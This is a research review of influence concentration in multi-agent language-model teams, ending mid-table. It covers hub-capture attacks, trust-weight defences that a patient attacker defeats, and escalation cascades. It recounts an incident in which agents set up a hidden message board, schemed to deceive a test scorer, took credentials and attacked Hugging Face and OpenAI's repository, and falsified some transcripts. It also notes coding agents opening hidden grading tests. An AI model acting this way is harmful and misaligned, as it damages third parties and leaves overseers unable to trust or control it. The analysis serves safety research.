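The results at each stage of the work suggest that spreading influence does not make a team more robust, despite the flat workflow's advantage.

| Fault | Flat workflow's advantage in success rate |
|---|---|
| Lost instruction to the worker | at most 0.5 percentage points |
| Lost result from a tool or website | at most 0.7 points |
| Lost evidence on its way to the verifier | about 66.5 points |
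| Altered evidence on its way to the verifier | about 42 points |

The additional link helps only with faults that occur after the worker has produced its evidence, because it delivers a second copy when the first is damaged. If the worker never receives its instructions, neither link has any evidence to carry. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage to an alternative path that preserves the evidence, a form of redundancy.

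Influence also isn't clearly less concentrated in the flat workflow, because one worker still supplies all the evidence and one agent still decides. The verifier probably has less influence, since the deciding agent can decide without it, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure influence shares. They could separate the two explanations by adding a second path without changing how much weight the deciding agent gives each of the other agents, or by changing those weights without adding a path.

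The size of the advantage also reflects the test's design. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affect evidence on its way to the verifier, which is where the additional link helps. Some tasks also count as successful only if the required evidence reaches the end of the workflow, so a loss of 97% doesn't mean that 97% of answers were wrong. In one run on a discussion forum, the final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because three fields of evidence were missing.

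Redundancy can also come from being able to repeat the same work. In the website administration tasks, the worker looks things up repeatedly, so it can ask again when a result goes missing. Zhou and colleagues followed 110 runs of one model in which a result went missing, all in workflows without the additional link. The worker later obtained another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

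A second path helps only if the fault doesn't reach it too. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues added a check that rejects faulty evidence and fetches it again.

| Where the fault strikes | Sequential, successes in 18 runs without and with the check | Flat, successes in 18 runs without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| The first delivery of evidence | 0 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| The first delivery and every repeat | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
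| Every path | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Sending another copy of corrupted evidence doesn't help either. The system has to obtain the information afresh from its source.

The flat workflow also did little to reduce silent failures, which give no immediate warning. They occurred in 16.6% of its runs, compared with 17.6% in the sequential workflow. Most came from messages that looked normal but had some content missing or changed. A hub that crashes is therefore easier to protect against than one that keeps sending plausible but incomplete messages.

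### A captured hub

An attacker who controls an agent can decide what it argues for and prevent it from changing its opinion. Abedini and colleagues used the Friedkin-Johnsen model to work out how much such an agent can achieve from different positions.

The result depends on how readily the other agents follow their neighbours. If an agent has stubbornness γ and keeps a fraction α of its remaining weight for its own current opinion, its final opinion gives its neighbours the weight

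ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − γ)α]

and its own original opinion the rest. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, ψ is 0.67, so the agent's final opinion is one third its own and two thirds its neighbours'.

In a star with a captured hub, the hub is the only neighbour each outer agent has. The attacker keeps its own opinion, and each of the other n − 1 agents moves a fraction ψ of the way towards it. The attacker's share of the group's average opinion is then

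1/n + ψ(n − 1)/n

The formulas for the other two positions also include the weight that normal agents give the attacker relative to their other neighbours. The next table assumes that normal agents give all neighbours the same weight and that ψ is 0.67.

| Attacker's position | Share with 5 agents | Share with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Any agent in a fully connected group | 0.47 | 0.03 |
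| Outer agent of a star | 0.35 | 0.02 |

Adding normal agents dilutes an attacker's influence almost completely unless the attacker is the hub. In a star network, the new agents also receive messages only from the hub, so each is as exposed as the first four agents.

If the normal agents in the model have no stubbornness, one agent that never changes its mind eventually converts the whole group, and its position affects only how fast this happens. In the equal-weight star, a captured hub moves every outer agent 88% of the way to its opinion in three rounds. A captured outer agent moves the hub 31% of the way in that time, and the other outer agents 17%. Keeping the discussion short therefore limits the damage from a captured outer agent but offers little protection against a captured hub.

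#### The experiment

Abedini and colleagues tested this ordering with groups of six agents, one of which defended a wrong answer throughout the discussion. They used only questions that all the normal agents got right by the end of a discussion with no attacker. They counted how often a normal agent that started with the right answer finished with a wrong one.

This happened 65% of the time when the attacker was the hub of a star, 33% when it was in a fully connected group, and 24% when it was an outer agent of a star. The ordering was the same as in the model.

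The results also fit the linear model's prediction about averages. An attacker who captures one of the six agents in a star at random gets the hub one time in six, so the expected success rate is (0.65 + 5 × 0.24)/6, or 31%, compared with 33% in the fully connected group. On these figures, a star is no more vulnerable than a fully connected group to a random capture, but it is far more vulnerable to an attacker who can choose which agent to capture.

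It is harder to say how much of the hub's advantage comes from influence. In this experiment, the other agents can hear only the hostile hub, so they can't point out its mistake to each other or find out that they agree. Letting the outer agents occasionally message each other directly would show how much of the 65% depends on that isolation. Zhou and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a large improvement, at least if the direct messages carry independent evidence.

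### Defending the group by adjusting trust

Based on the model, several defences could help. One is to add agents, which dilutes an attacker's influence. Increasing the number of agents from four to eight generally did reduce the attacker's success, though it helped least when the attacker was the hub. Another is to make agents more stubborn, which makes them harder to mislead but also makes it harder for them to agree when another agent has a good argument. Abedini and colleagues therefore concentrated on lowering the weight of unreliable agents.

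The system's owner tests the agents on questions with known answers. Each agent gives an initial answer before reading the others' answers, and the owner scores these initial answers to set the agent's trust weight. In one version, the weight is the square of the agent's accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. The owner attaches these weights to the agents' messages and instructs the agents to follow the most trusted among them instead of the majority.

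There were three versions:

- Warm-up sets the weights from ten questions at the start and never changes them.
- Random checks start with equal weights and update them on a random 20% of the questions.
- The combined version sets the weights during a warm-up and then updates them with random checks.

Abedini and colleagues tried these with five models. They also tested an attacker that answers honestly during the warm-up and then misleads the group. The table gives the attacker's success rate, averaged over positions, with each model counting equally.

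| Attacker | Defence | Average success rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hostile | None | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.49 |
| Always hostile | Random checks | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.35 |
| Always hostile | Warm-up | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Honest at first | Warm-up | 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.95 |
| Honest at first | Combined | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.36 |

These tests used a single combination of personality instructions, so the undefended rate isn't comparable with the rates of 65%, 33% and 24% from the main experiment.

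Against an attacker that is always hostile, the defence works well for most models. With MiniMax M2.5, however, the attack success rate rose from 0.10 to 0.16 when random checks were used, although the paper describes the reduction as consistent across models. Against the patient attacker, the warm-up more than triples the average attack success rate, and the combined version only brings it back to its level without any defence. Compared with no defence, the combined version did better for two models and worse for three.

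The warm-up backfires because the defence concentrates influence on agents that have performed well. If one of those agents is the attacker, it gains the influence that the defence took from the others. Abedini and colleagues describe this as a worst case, because the attacker knows exactly when the warm-up happens. But an agent could also become unreliable without an attack, for instance when the questions move outside its field, and its frozen weight would still give it the same influence over the others.

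The defence has other drawbacks. Someone has to supply questions with known answers that agents cannot tell apart from the real ones. Someone also has to calculate and distribute the weights. Whoever controls that step can decide which agents the whole group believes, so it becomes another central point to protect.

According to the theory, this defence is also weakest when the hub is captured. Trust weights divide an agent's attention among its neighbours, and an outer agent in a star has only one neighbour, the hub, so in the model the hub's success doesn't depend on its trust weight. In practice, a low score beside the hub's messages might persuade agents to keep their own opinions, which would reduce ψ. The averages in the table combine all the positions, so they don't show whether this happened.

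### Capturing several agents at once

An attacker who controls several agents can have more influence than one who controls a single agent, and the relevant score in the linear model is then the top-k share. The more concentrated the influence, the fewer agents the attacker needs for a given share. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measures how many agents it takes to overturn a convention.

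The experiment used a version of the naming game in which pairs of agents try to say the same word. All 10,000 agents began by agreeing on one of two words. A fixed group of committed agents always said the other. The critical fraction is the smallest committed group that converts the whole population in at least half of 200 runs.

Running live language models at this scale would take too much computation, so each simulated agent followed a table of probabilities that earlier research had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or Phi-4. The table gives the model's chance of producing each word for every possible memory of its last five interactions.

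Passaro and colleagues placed the committed agents in different parts of two networks. One was very uneven, with half its agents having four or five links and a few having up to 100. The other had far fewer large hubs. These are the median critical fractions over the four models, eleven pairs of words and both directions of change:

| Committed agents' position | Uneven network | More even network |
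|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the uneven network, an attacker who targets the hubs needs to capture about a sixth as many agents as one who picks agents at random.

Most of this difference seems to come from how often hubs interact. If the simulation picks links at random, an agent's number of interactions is proportional to its number of links. Agents in the uneven network have 8.6 links on average, but the best-connected 2.5% average 55, so they account for about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents account for the same share, and the least-connected 35%, with about four links each, account for roughly 16% or 17%.

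The three critical fractions therefore make up almost the same share of the conversation, even though they correspond to very different numbers of agents. The match is rough, and it could be partly luck because it uses medians over very different cases. But it suggests that a hub's only special power in this game is that it takes part in more interactions. Concentration helps the attacker because it gives a small number of agents the necessary share.

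When committed agents were placed at random, the uneven network was harder to overturn than the more even one, which resembles the classic finding about random deletions. However, the uneven network had nearly twice as many links per agent. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, denser networks generally took larger committed groups to overturn, so density may explain the difference better than unevenness does.

The language model and the words could matter even more than position. For six word pairs, 1 to 32 committed agents in 10,000 were enough to make a Llama population adopt the word it already tended to prefer...

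At the other extreme, 27 of the tested combinations needed at least 95% of the population. In this game, no word can be proved wrong and the agents don't give reasons, so the percentages are weak evidence about teams that argue over facts.

### When most of the agents are faulty

In distributed computer systems, the most general kind of failure is a Byzantine fault, in which a component may do anything, including sending different false messages to different neighbours. Classical methods guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of the components are faulty.

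Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents can exceed this limit. In their most extreme test, six of seven agents were faulty. The faulty agents ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but weren't hostile, while the one normal agent ran on GPT-4o mini. Zheng and colleagues also picked the ten questions in each set so that the stronger model would do well and the weaker one badly.

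With six faulty agents, the faulty-hub and faulty-outer-agent cases differ only in the position of the one strong agent. The next table gives the agents' average accuracy before and after discussion.

| Questions | Strong agent is the hub | Strong agent is an outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 64%, then 87% | 71%, then 74% |
| Safety questions | 34%, then 94% | 23%, then 34% |

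A strong hub corrected nearly all the weaker agents on the safety questions, whereas a strong outer agent helped far less. The group answered nine of the ten safety questions correctly with the strong hub, but only one with the strong outer agent. Concentrating influence can therefore help a team when the hub is its best agent, but make it much less accurate when the hub is one of the worst. On arithmetic, the two arrangements differed by only one question (nine right compared with eight).

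Zheng and colleagues also placed the weaker agents at the most central points of random graphs and at the roots of trees. They conclude that fault tolerance stays strong even when faulty agents occupy critical positions. This is hard to reconcile with the safety results for the star network.

None of this shows that the classical limit has changed. That limit covers components that coordinate false answers, and a weaker model that makes unintentional mistakes is much easier to guard against. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives further reasons why the classical guarantees don't carry over to these agents. The guarantees assume that components behave deterministically and that others can verify what they do, but a language model can give different answers to the same message, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. They also assume a fixed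 number of faulty components, but a compromise can spread from agent to agent.

Zheng and colleagues' defence gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents report their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers estimates it from the model's internal activity.

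With the internal estimate, the group's final answer was right on all ten questions of both sets, in every topology. But when the strong agent was at the edge of a star, only 29% of the individual agents (two in seven, presumably the strong agent and the hub) finished with the right answer. The group's answer was still right because the final step compares the confidence of all seven agents, regardless of topology. That step is also a central point, and the test assumes that it works.

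The version that asks agents for their confidence was less dependable. On the safety questions, with the strong agent at the edge of a star network, average accuracy fell from 17% to 4%. A hostile agent could also claim to be certain.

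## Concentrated influence and unsafe escalation

Harm in a group of agents doesn't require an attacker. Agents that nobody has captured can start doing something harmful or unauthorised, and others can join in or go further. This is escalation, and influence can drive it in three ways:

- Orders: an influential agent tells others to take part, and they obey.
- Copying: one agent discovers how to do something harmful, and agents that learn of it do the same.
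- Thresholds: each agent joins once enough others have.

Only orders require the same agent to keep a large share of the influence. When agents copy a discovery, the discoverer has great influence over that event, but a different agent can make the next discovery. With thresholds, influence can be spread across most of the group.

### Ten agents without a leader

The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed threshold models in 1978 to explain riots and other collective behaviour. In these models, an agent's threshold is the number of participants it must see before it joins. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, give an example with ten agents, one with each threshold from 0 to 9. The agent with threshold 0 acts on its own. The agent with threshold 1 then sees one participant and joins, which is enough for the agent with threshold 2, and so on until all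 ten have joined.

Another group has five agents with threshold 0 and five with threshold 9. The average threshold is 4.5 in both groups, but here only five agents act, because each of the others needs nine others to act first. If the agent with threshold 1 in the original group had a threshold of 2 instead, only one agent would act.

A removal test measures how concentrated influence is in the original group. Removing the agent with threshold 0 keeps all nine others from joining, and removing the agent with threshold 1 keeps out eight. The number falls by one with each higher threshold, reaching zero for the last agent, and the total is 45. The most influential agent has a share of 9/45, or 0.2. The Herfindahl index is 0.14 and the effective number of agents is 7.1.

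Now suppose that nine agents do whatever a tenth tells them. The tenth is the only agent whose removal stops any others, and it stops all nine, so the Herfindahl index is 1. All ten agents take part in both cases, so the number of participants doesn't show how concentrated influence is.

Copies of one language model may well have similar thresholds. If all ten agents had a threshold of 3, two participants would attract nobody, but three would bring in the other seven at once. Such a group could behave safely in many tests and then escalate completely.

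### When coordination and harm use the same channels

Granovetter's agents count participants, so everyone's example carries the same weight. Harris and Topaz give each pair of agents its own weight. They designed their model for human institutions such as banks and police departments, and it has no data from AI agents. Agent i joins when

Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ θᵢ

Here xⱼ is 1 if agent j has joined and 0 if not, and wᵢⱼ is the pressure that j's participation puts on i. The threshold θᵢ is the pressure from others that i needs in order to join, on top of any from the institution's rules and incentives. Agents that have joined never leave.

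From this they derive an exact test of safety. If the k strongest pressures on every agent add up to less than that agent's threshold, no group of up to k harmful agents can draw in anyone else. Otherwise, at least one such group can.

Their most important assumption is that the channels that let members coordinate also carry harm, so an agent that responds readily to useful requests responds just as readily to harmful ones. Suppose five agents each have a threshold of 0.5 and need a total pressure of 0.8 from the others to coordinate well. The next table compares three ways of supplying that pressure. To calculate the effective number, it treats the pressures as weights in the DeGroot model and lets each agent keep 0.2 for itself.

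| Whom each agent responds to | Effective number of agents | Single agents that could draw in everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous agent in a ring (0.8) | 5.0 | any of the five |
| In a star, the hub (0.8); the hub responds to each outer agent (0.2) | 3.2 | only the hub |
| Each of the other four (0.2) | 5.0 | none |

Influence is spread evenly in both the ring and the fully connected group, but the ring is the least safe of the three networks and the fully connected group is the safest. In the ring, each agent depends on a single source, so one harmful agent can push its neighbour over the threshold, and that neighbour can do the same to the next. In the fully connected group, it takes three harmful agents to push the other two over the threshold. The star is safer than the ring against one harmful agent at a random position, even though its influence is more concentrated. Safety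 in this model depends on how much each agent relies on a few sources, which a concentration score for the whole group can miss.

Spreading an agent's sources over r peers can reduce the pressure from one harmful peer to 1/r of the total. Harris and Topaz prove that no arrangement meeting the same coordination requirement can do better. The protection disappears once r peers turn harmful together, a particular danger if they all run on the same model.

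The conflict between coordination and safety depends on the shared-channel assumption, and it would be smaller if agents could reliably distinguish harmful requests from useful ones. The assumption that no agent ever leaves is also strict, since an agent can stop taking part when another objects.

#### The epidemic comparison

For large groups, Harris and Topaz use a simpler model that resembles the spread of a disease. Every agent feels a pressure equal to a constant α times the fraction of the group that has joined. Whether a small outbreak grows depends on

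λ₀ = α × f(0⁺)

where f(0⁺) is the density of agents whose thresholds are just above zero. This number plays the role of the basic reproduction number in epidemiology, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If λ₀ is above 1, even a tiny outbreak grows. If it is below 1, a small enough outbreak stays small.

Suppose α is 0.5. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their density is 1 and λ₀ is 0.5. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the density is 2.5 and λ₀ is 1.25. Every participant adds the same pressure in both cases, so escalation can grow without any concentration of influence.

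Clustering can also make a group unstable. In one example, a susceptible subgroup would score 1.3 in isolation and a resistant one 0.6. When influence flows equally within and between the subgroups, the combined score is 0.95, and the group is stable. When 80% of influence stays within each subgroup, the score rises to 1.09, and the group becomes unstable once that share passes about 65%. A team whose agents are mostly influenced by copies of themselves could in principle have this problem, although nobody has estimated the model's parameters for AI agents here.

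### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives evidence on how the agents organised themselves. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

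The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to retrieve a hidden string by exploiting a specified security flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, so the intended communication graph had no arrows. But some agents found they could leave messages in a shared software repository, and one set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

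The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained improperly. They hoped to find information about this scorer on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

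#### The case for a few coordinators

On 9 July, about ten hours after the board began, a new agent took over its founder's notes and started organising hundreds of agents to find ways to deceive the scorer. While active, this early coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July.

Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the early coordinator. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the true proportion is wide, from about 17% to 48%.

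These figures are high for one agent among 1,200, but they don't show that a single agent was in command. If no other agent sent more assignments than the early coordinator, its 10% share means the effective number of agents giving assignments was between 10 and 100. Assignment counts also measure activity rather than influence.

One project gives better evidence that the early coordinator had influence. Several agents had tried to collect information about the scorer while it checked their answers, which risked spoiling their own results. This work had largely stopped after the morning of 9 July. The early coordinator then made it a priority, put other agents in charge and told them to recruit volunteers whose runs were nearly over. On 11 July, one recruit obtained part of the information they wanted.

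Recruiters could also put pressure on agents. One agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, which would probably make it fail its task. It seems to have given in after another agent argued that the result would help hundreds of others.

#### The case for participation without central command

METR states that the early coordinator "was not a primary coordinator of the attack", although it sent some assignments once the attack was under way. Different agents took the main steps.

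| Time (UTC) | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | The board's founder asks about access to Hugging Face | Some agents start looking for credentials |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent called 38148c finds working credentials and posts them | Agents request access to private datasets |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c finds a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduces it | Participation rises from about 20% of agents on the board to over 90% |
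| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent called JAN183411 gains deeper access | JAN183411 becomes a coordinator, and agents specialise in different parts of the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many runs end at once | Activity falls sharply |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents | The attack ends |

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. The busiest hour for joining was 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July, about seven hours before JAN183411 made its discovery and began coordinating. Its orders therefore can't explain why most of these agents joined.

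METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined in that hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| A direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

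The figures fit agents copying one another better than agents following orders. Hundreds of similar agents had the same goal and could read about the same opportunity. Thresholds may also have contributed, with some agents joining only once enough others had. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The speed of the rise doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because news of the discovery spread while the number of participants was growing. To separate them, an experiment would have to show some agents the discovery without telling them how many others had joined.

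Orders and copying also reinforced each other. 38148c had probably looked for credentials because another agent asked it to. That agent later saw the discovery on the board, dropped its own project and created a place to organise the attack. JAN183411 became a coordinator only after making a discovery of its own. Influence therefore became concentrated partly because of the escalation.

The attack might not have depended on any particular agent. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it replaced the repository on 6 July. The new agents started on the evening of 7 July and were leaving each other messages again within a day. They had another board running about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. If agents repeat each other's inventions this often, removing the founder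 or 38148c may only have delayed the attack. METR didn't rerun the events without them, so this is an inference.

Agents could also restrain each other. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. 38148c objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the other agent dropped the idea. Another agent refused to join the attack. But such restraint was rare, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. One agent invited objections to a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead.

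#### Why the attack slowed

An AI classification identified eleven agents as the attack's main coordinators. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. A large fraction of the other agents stopped at the same moment, so the drop doesn't establish that the attack depended on the coordinators. METR thinks an external process probably ended these runs. The agents had also found little about the scorer, which gave those remaining less reason to continue. How much each of these factors contributed to the drop can't be determined from the events.

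Later events suggest that the group could replace its coordinators. On 13 July, another agent became an important coordinator of a renewed effort to break into OpenAI's own repository, and agents obtained administrator credentials. The new coordinator may also have directed what remained of the attack on Hugging Face.

The coordinators probably influenced how the agents divided the work more than whether they joined. Testing this would require rerunning the incident in a sealed environment, once without the coordinators' messages and once without the posts about the discoveries.

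#### Limits of the investigation

The investigators couldn't read everything, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the participants. METR warns that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the activity was, which would inflate the apparent role of the coordinators. The investigators didn't carefully check the classification of reasons for joining. The coordinator's share of assignments is also uncertain because it combines results from two ways of identifying an assignment.

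The records covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board, although the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents.

The selection of agents affects the result more, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and the transcripts include only those that used the board. Over 90% participation among agents already cooperating there doesn't show how readily a typical agent would join an attack. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which may have made them more willing to accept assignments.

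### Harmful minorities in larger groups

Nobody had instructed the agents in the incident to be harmful, but in *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) planted harmful agents in a simulated financial market and measured how many it took to cause a collapse. Agents exchanged messages over a social network and traded for 30 simulated days. In the main scenario, the harmful agents promoted an asset to push up its price and then sold it. A run counted as a collapse only if the harmful information spread widely and either prices became severely distorted or trading came under severe strain.

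Zhang and colleagues ran groups of 100 to 2,000 agents, with twelve runs for each combination of group size and fraction of harmful agents. Collapse was rare when that fraction was low and became common as it rose through a narrow range.

| Agents in the group | Harmful fraction at which half the runs collapse | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | about 5 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

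A group 20 times as large therefore needed about nine times as many harmful agents. The larger group is safer if an attacker can add only a fixed number of them. In runs with the same number of harmful agents, a tenfold increase in group size cut the severity of the disruption to about a sixth. But the larger group is more vulnerable if each agent has the same chance of becoming harmful, as might happen with a flaw in a shared model, because a smaller fraction of harmful agents is enough.

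In experiments with groups of 300 and 1,000 agents, doubling the average number of links lowered the harmful fraction needed for a collapse by 1.7 percentage points, a large change from a starting point of only a few per cent. Making agents follow social information more closely had no clear effect. In this market, the number of agents that harmful information could reach mattered more than how strongly each agent responded to it.

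The results provide little evidence about language models in particular, because simple rules controlled most of the agents and the pattern was similar when rules controlled all of them. The pattern also depended on the type of manipulation. In a scenario where harmful agents faked trading volume, the market never collapsed, even when they made up 12% of the group.

Doubling the average number of links also differs from concentrating influence, because it adds links instead of moving existing ones to a few agents. Hostile hubs would probably make a collapse easier, as they made conversion easier in Passaro and colleagues' naming game, but honest and sceptical hubs might slow the spread of harmful information. A direct test would fix the number of links and harmful agents, vary how evenly the links are distributed, and place the harmful agents at the hubs in some runs and at random in others.

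## Whether a concentration score predicts failure

Suppose star teams and chain teams both fail on 30% of their tasks. Most failures in the stars come from a hub that approves bad work, while most in the chains come from an agent that leaves out something the next one needs. When a star team fails, an engineer can therefore check the hub first. But knowing a team's shape doesn't help the engineer choose which team to deploy, because both fail equally often.

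*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* diagnoses runs that have already failed, using a two-stage method based on the failures typical of each topology. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) also deals with the kind of trouble a team has, but does so in advance. It predicts that centralised coding teams will suffer more from one slow agent, and decentralised teams more from conflicting edits and extra messages.

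A concentration score predicts failure only if it is calculated before the failures occur and teams with different scores then fail at different rates, even after accounting for their size, topology and ordinary accuracy. None of the studies below tests this. Kim and colleagues' regression predicted results for configurations that were not used to fit it, but it did not include a concentration score.

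### Predictions made before the agents run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, predict which agents will give a wrong answer before any of them has written a word. Their program, HalluProp, reads the question, each agent's role description and the communication graph. It estimates the probability πᵢ that agent i would err on its own and the probability tⱼᵢ that an error passes from agent j to agent i. Agent i's total risk is then

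hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) Π(1 − tⱼᵢhⱼ)

where the product runs over the agents that send messages to i. Suppose an agent has a risk of 0.1 on its own and hears from one other agent, whose risk is 0.5. If an error passes along that link 40% of the time, the first agent's total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

About 85% of the time, HalluProp assigned a higher risk to an agent that erred than to one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. In tests with GPT-3.5, this fell from 85% to 72% when the program ignored how many links each agent had, so an agent's position helps to predict whether it will err. But some agents had irrelevant or misleading role descriptions, and part of HalluProp's success may come from detecting those.

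The measure also compares agents with each other rather than comparing teams. Jiang and colleagues did the same when they found that an agent's Semantic Shapley Value predicts how much damage the agent does when it goes wrong. A team can have one very risky agent and still fail less often than a team whose risk is spread evenly.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, do compare whole teams. Their agents updated a small record twelve times according to fixed rules. The researchers added 15 to a number in the record and measured how far the final number moved. They compared this with a score calculated from the graph alone, the condition number of

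M = (I − γP)⁻¹

P divides each agent's weight equally among its links, and γ is 0.9. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which M can stretch a set of inputs, so a high value means some disturbances grow much more than others.

| Topology | Condition number | Average change in the final number |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 12 agents | 9.95 | 238 |
| Fully connected group of 4 | 13.00 | 247 |
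| Star of 5 | 28.61 | 444 |

The two rankings match, but with three topologies they would match by chance one time in six. Parks and Alharthi tested three scores against three outcomes, so the chance of at least one perfect match was about 42% if the scores were independent. They acknowledge that comparing three ranks has essentially no statistical power. The difference between the chain and the fully connected group is also well within the noise. The results still show that the star was more sensitive than the other two, but they cover only one star network.

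Another of their scores, the spectral radius, ranked the topologies for accumulated error in exactly the reverse of the correct order. Parks and Alharthi proposed a correction after seeing this result and report that it recovers the right order. But the formula as printed gives the chain a score of 1 and the other two topologies about 5, so the order is still reversed.

Neither score measures influence, because the calculation uses only the links. The equal-weight and self-weighting stars would have the same condition number, even though their hubs have very different shares of influence.

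### Coding teams that formed no hub

Destefanis and Aste could observe both concentration and success because they also tested the finished program from each of their 1,902 coding runs. The teams had up to eight agents in the main experiments and sixteen in an extension. Each team was either flat or had one agent that was designated coordinator in its instructions, and the researchers forbade, allowed or required coordination through shared files. They ran each configuration ten times with the same language model.

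The researchers expected a coordinator to help most when two agents held contradictory versions of a rule and someone had to resolve the conflict. With four agents and files allowed, teams with a coordinator succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and flat teams in 12 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With eight agents, flat teams did better under one file policy, so the researchers repeated those runs.

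They had a particular reason to do so. In 234 of the original runs, agents had found and opened the hidden tests that would grade their program. For the repeat, the researchers replaced the tests with decoys. Agents still opened the decoy test file in 80% of the 244 new runs, but it contained nothing useful. These are the success rates of the eight-agent teams with contradictory rules:

| Shared files | Flat, original | Coordinator, original | Flat, repeat | Coordinator, repeat |
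|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 100% | 60% | 67% | 66% |
| Allowed | 90% | 80% | 84% | 74% |
| Required | 90% | 90% | 77% | 83% |

In the repeat, the flat teams' large advantage without files disappeared, and none of the remaining differences was statistically significant. Naming a coordinator therefore had no reliable effect on success. But this can't settle whether concentration matters, because no hub formed in either kind of team. Destefanis and Aste leave testing a star network with enforced routes for later work.

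Runs with more messages and file writing failed more often, and runs with more file reading succeeded more often, but these associations explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. The extra messages may also result from failure, since a team in difficulty has more to discuss.

A score based on message counts from one batch of runs may also fail to describe the next batch. The researchers collected the flat runs twice with identical instructions, and in one configuration the average was 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other.

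#### A possible early warning

Agents in these teams began with a round of introductions, which the researchers call a handshake. In one collection, on the task with a divided specification, 90% of the pairs that ever exchanged a message had done so by about a fifth of the way through the conversation. In the other collection, the eight-agent teams took until about three fifths of the way through to reach 90%.

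Destefanis and Aste suggest the handshake as an early-warning signal for failing runs but haven't tested it. Their timeline spans a run's first message to its last, so nobody can calculate the signal until the run is over. A live warning would have to use a measure available during the run, such as the number of new pairs in the first five minutes.

The clearest failure was in the eight-agent teams that never agreed on rounding, all of which failed. Teams of two and four agents completed the same calculation in nine of ten runs. In the smaller teams, one agent owned both of the steps that had to agree, while in the eight-agent teams, a different agent owned each step. Checking whether every shared decision has an owner might therefore predict more failures than a concentration score would, although this example comes from a single task.

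### Authority in a simulated factory

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, varied who had the authority to decide. Their agents ran a simulated factory with five areas and twelve cells (groups of machines). They had to schedule ten jobs while machines broke down and orders arrived. The researchers compared four ways of organising them:

- In the centralised scheme, a plant agent assigns work directly to a cell, which can't refuse.
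- In the hierarchical scheme, the plant agent chooses an area, and the area's agent chooses a cell.
- In the heterarchical scheme, cells bid for work and can refuse it.
- In the holonic scheme, cells can refuse work, and an area tries to move it to another of its cells before the plant agent steps in.

The table averages the results over three language models and two software frameworks, with 30 runs for each combination.

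| Scheme | Runs that ended early | Unfinished jobs, out of 10 | Lateness of finished jobs | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
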